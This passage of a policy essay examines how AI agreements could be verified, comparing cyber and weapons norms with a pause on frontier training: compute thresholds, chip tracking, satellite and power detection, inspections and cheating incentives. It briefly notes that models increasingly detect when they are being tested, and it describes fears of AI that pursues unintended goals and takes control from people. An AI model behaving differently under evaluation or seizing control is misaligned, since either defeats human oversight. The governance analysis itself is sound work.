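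Even that rule would leave power stations and hospitals open to attack if a person approved it. It could prevent accidents and make it harder for a government to blame its software. But outsiders could not check whether a person had approved an operation, because a destroyed computer holds no record of who gave the order. Sealed records like those Gubrud and Altmann propose for drones would help only if states admitted the operations were theirs, and most cyber operations are secret.

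### The four questions

Of these rules, a ban on intruding into nuclear command systems is the easiest to justify, because a violation could endanger the violator too. The ban's weakness is that the few people likely to discover a violation would probably keep it secret.

| | UN infrastructure norm | US-China agreement on theft | Ban on intruding into nuclear command | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
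| **How clear is the definition?** | Clear for a blackout; unclear for access and in wartime | Clear for the theft, unclear for its purpose | Clear for purely nuclear systems; unclear for shared ones | Unclear unless it specifies what the person must approve |
| **What trace does a violation leave?** | Visible disruption, but often weak evidence of who caused it | Intrusions that companies can count, if they detect them | Traces that only the victim can see and may hide | Almost none |
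| **What do checks reveal?** | How the accuser obtained its evidence | The same, plus which companies were vulnerable | Weaknesses in the victim's nuclear forces | Secret operations and orders |
| **What does a cheater gain?** | Little in peacetime; possibly a decisive delay at the start of a war | Years of other companies' research | Valuable intelligence, or a small chance of disarming an enemy at the risk of nuclear war | Speed and scale |

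## What checking a general pause on AI would take

A hacker needs little equipment, but training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Supporters of a general pause hope to count those chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union counted missile silos. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would have banned developing AI with more computing power than a "Moratorium Threshold". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington.

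### What a pause could forbid

A pause could limit the computation that goes into training a model, the abilities of the finished model, or research into better methods. One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft treaty. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

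- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to report the training in advance, open its code and data to inspectors, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10²³ operations.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers. They are clear, but nobody knows whether they are the right ones. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit to be cautious. It would have made DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, illegal, since that model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four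 proposals that specify a limit, and two of them set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI does.

A limit on capability would more directly address what people fear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one such proposal, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The two governments would have to agree on when AI had reached that level, and they could test a model only after it had been trained. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

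MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The hardest boundary to define is between restricted and permitted research. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training over many sites, or improves AI chips. It would allow work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. But a method that helps a program learn to recognise tumours from fewer scans might also make a general model cheaper to train. An international technical body would decide such cases.

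The draft by Scher and colleagues covers research as well as computing because better methods would otherwise make the limit on computing ineffective. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, without monitoring. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would take about five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After three more years of progress at the historical rate, they could train an equally capable model in about 67 days.

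### Finding the chips

Production records are the best place to start because few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and the draft would halt production at any factory where they couldn't do this. China is building its own supply chain, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a secret factory for leading AI chips.

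Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Some may be in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there by 2025.

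Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared buildings and register its location and its chips' serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A government could leave a secret site off the register, as India or Pakistan could with the lists of nuclear sites they exchange. But inspectors could compare the register with sales records, and they would have good reason to investigate a large purchase with no matching entry.

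Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that.

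Electricity records have a similar limit. AI data centres, unlike most offices, use power at a steady rate day and night, but so do cold stores and telephone exchanges. In 2023, researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips, which is too many to inspect.

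### How detection depends on the limit

Suppose that a government secretly trains a model on 1,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the time needed to reach MIRI's limit is:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The site would draw only a megawatt or two, including cooling. The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, at least 500 times as much. Satellite images would almost certainly show a gigawatt site, but probably wouldn't reveal this one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could also finish the training faster, in only 11.7 days, if they used less precise arithmetic and left less of their capacity idle.

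The same calculation for other limits and sites gives:

| Limit on training | 1,000 chips (1–2 megawatts) | 10,000 chips (10–20 megawatts) | 100,000 chips (100–200 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ operations** | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10²⁵ operations** | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| **10²⁷ operations** | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

If a pause limited training runs to 10²⁷ operations, a cheater would need a site that satellites can easily see to exceed the limit within a year. But that limit would allow developers to use over 300 times as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A government negotiating a pause would have to choose between a limit it could check from space and one low enough to stop most progress.

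*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. With the assumptions above, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, so these methods suit a limit well above MIRI's.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put a data centre underground or inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not then rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

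### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can run existing models, which the draft allows, and train new ones, so finding a data centre is not enough to establish whether it complies. Missiles and drones with targeting software are hard to check for the same reason, but a data centre stays in one place and inspectors can remain there. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, seal equipment and install cameras, but they could not tell what a chip was calculating by looking at it.

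The operator would therefore declare what each group of chips was doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check declarations about training. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model, and the developer would keep a record of the code and data. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and see whether they got the same result. The check would have to run on computers that both sides trusted, and the developer might still construct a false record that passed.

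Repeating the declared work would not reveal work the operator had left out. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how much power the chips use and checking whether the declared work accounts for it. For example, it would be suspicious if a hall ran at full power but its declared work needed only half its chips. A small secret project could still stay within the margin of error.

Other devices could sample the data passing between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so inspectors might simply require slower cables. The limit would be fairly easy to check, but it would stop working if researchers learned to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

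The most informative method would use the chips themselves. Each chip could sign a certificate recording the code and data it had used, or block work that inspectors had not approved. But a chip's owner can attack it in private for as long as necessary. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in existing hardware, and replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

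Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls good enough to resist a government would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site and switching off any chips whose work nobody can verify. Switching chips off is the most reliable check, but it would stop the permitted uses that make the agreement tolerable.

### Whistleblowers and secret research

People may be better than instruments at revealing a secret project, as they were with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could let people working on AI projects report violations anonymously and offer them rewards or asylum. Inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could try to recruit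 them. Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Such a team could be smaller now that AI does more of the work.

Inspectors could follow up a tip with a short-notice inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand one at any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has used this right, perhaps because an accusation that proved false would be embarrassing.

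Research restrictions depend even more on people because experiments need so little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the technical improvements behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. One of the 28 possible measures Scher lists is to have AI systems review the companies' code and report only suspected violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see the rest.

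Inspectors could also look for new methods in any large training project they were already monitoring. A secret laboratory that invented a better method would then be unable to use it at a monitored data centre. This check becomes less useful if the method is so efficient that the laboratory can run it on its own chips. And once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need hardly any experts, so inspectors will have few people to interview.

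The methods differ greatly in how ready they are:

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Production and sales records** | Who received chips | Companies have records, but no international system tracks every chip |
| **Register of data centres** | Where governments say their chips are | Ready once governments agree |
| **Satellites and power records** | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Ready |
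| **On-site inspection** | How many chips a site has and whether anyone has moved them | Routine at nuclear sites; new for data centres |
| **Repeating declared work** | Whether the declared training took place | Researchers have designed tests but have not ruled out forgery |
| **Power sensors and data sampling** | Undeclared work at a known site | Needs development |
| **On-chip certificates** | What code and data a chip used | Basic features exist, but governments could probably defeat them |
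| **Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence** | Secret sites and attempts to deceive inspectors | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a "red team" to attack new verification methods and publish the results, including failures. This would be valuable because a government that relied on a method with a hidden flaw might be worse off than one that knew it could not check compliance.

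### Why a pause might be easier to check than a weapon

A pause on large training projects is easier to check in two respects than a rule about software in weapons. Each large project uses a lot of equipment, and it runs for weeks or months, so inspectors have many chances to find it. By contrast, a drone may break a rule in a second, and an automatic launch system might operate only once.

A pause would also leave inspectors some margin for error. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations and they overlooked a few thousand chips, the owner of those chips would still need decades to exceed it. A nuclear launch rule has no such margin, because a single hidden program is enough to violate it. The margin for a pause shrinks as the limit gets lower, and MIRI's limit leaves very little.

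### Why it might be harder

Inspectors would need access to many civilian sites. The draft's threshold of 16 H100 chips would subject universities and ordinary companies to inspection, as well as the leading AI developers. Their computers hold trade secrets and customers' data, and military and intelligence agencies have AI chips too. The draft would allow lighter checks at the most sensitive sites, but a government could most easily hide a violation there.

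Baker and colleagues propose running tests on sealed computers that report only whether a model complies. If this worked, inspectors could check compliance with less risk to the inspected state's secrets. But that state would have to trust that the computer did nothing else, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, accuses both the United States and China of making a "category error" in their July 2025 AI plans by treating AI as a type of weapon that states could count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. This is a good argument against capping AI capabilities directly, but a weaker one against limiting training, because chips and factories are what inspectors would count. NIPP also considers China behind in important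 areas and suspects it of wanting to slow everyone else down while it catches up.

Countries could also stay outside the agreement and keep developing AI. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could deter or disrupt their projects. That is plausible if both the United States and China join, because most other countries depend on one or the other for AI hardware. Such control would not help if either country left.

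Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on computation or capability could last indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences. MIRI hopes for a pause that could last decades, which would require its research restrictions to work for that long.

### What a cheater gains as the pause goes on

The gain from cheating could be enormous. A state that secretly built much better AI might get new weapons, faster scientific research and an economic lead that others could not close. It could also copy the finished model onto any number of chips, whereas a state secretly building missiles has to make each one.

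Gan models how this temptation changes during a pause. In the example, a follower is six months behind the leading country. It does its own research and also closes about 11 percent of the gap each month by copying the leader. If only the leader pauses, the follower soon has less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries pause, the leader has those 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and resume its own work. That time shrinks as the pause continues, because both countries keep adding chips for permitted uses. Gan assumes that their computing capacity doubles every six months, in which case a follower that started cheating after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The agreement needs more monitoring when there is less time to respond.

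In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Even 31.8 months is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, since Gan chose most of the inputs. The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets monitoring reveals, so it may be too optimistic. But governments could slow the process by limiting chip production, which MIRI's draft would let them do. This would restrict one of the world's most valuable industries, including the production of chips for uses that nobody wants to ban.

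An open violation could be faster still. Under the draft, countries would keep their large data centres to run existing models, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. With a million H100s, the training run would pass MIRI's limit in about 42 minutes, though a superintelligent system would presumably take much more computation. Destroying the chips instead would give other countries years to respond, but MIRI decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI.

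### What narrow military rules would leave out

Many supporters of a pause would say that ease of verification is the wrong way to choose between agreements, because narrow military rules do not address the danger that worries them most. Scher and colleagues fear that companies will build AI that pursues goals nobody intended and becomes capable enough to take control from people. The Lima statement does not limit the training of such a system, nor would a ban on drones that attack people or a promise not to attack power stations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

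Someone who shares this fear could reasonably prefer a pause that is hard to verify over narrow rules that states follow perfectly, while someone who thinks the danger is remote would see the pause as giving up a great deal to prevent it. Research on verification can't settle their disagreement about how likely the danger is.

The narrow rules would still be needed during a pause, because armies could keep using every model they already had. Baker and colleagues point out that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Ukraine's $150 targeting modules would probably remain legal under MIRI's draft, and so would Perimeter, which used no modern AI.

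### The four questions

A limit on training is the easiest kind of pause to check, but it probably won't stay effective without the research restrictions, which are the hardest to check.

| | Limit on training computation | Limit on capability | Limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How clear is the definition?** | Clear as a number, though the number allows more capable models as methods improve | Unclear, because tests can miss abilities | Unclear where general methods and permitted applications overlap |
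| **What trace does a violation leave?** | Buildings and power use above about 10 megawatts; little below that | The model's behaviour, if the developer lets anyone see it | A few chips, and people who may talk |
| **What do checks reveal?** | Where the chips are and, without good safeguards, trade and military secrets | The model's abilities and weaknesses | Researchers' code, plans and communications |
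| **What does a cheater gain?** | Possibly a decisive lead, which takes less time to achieve as chips accumulate | The same | Cheaper training, which also makes the computing limit easier to break |
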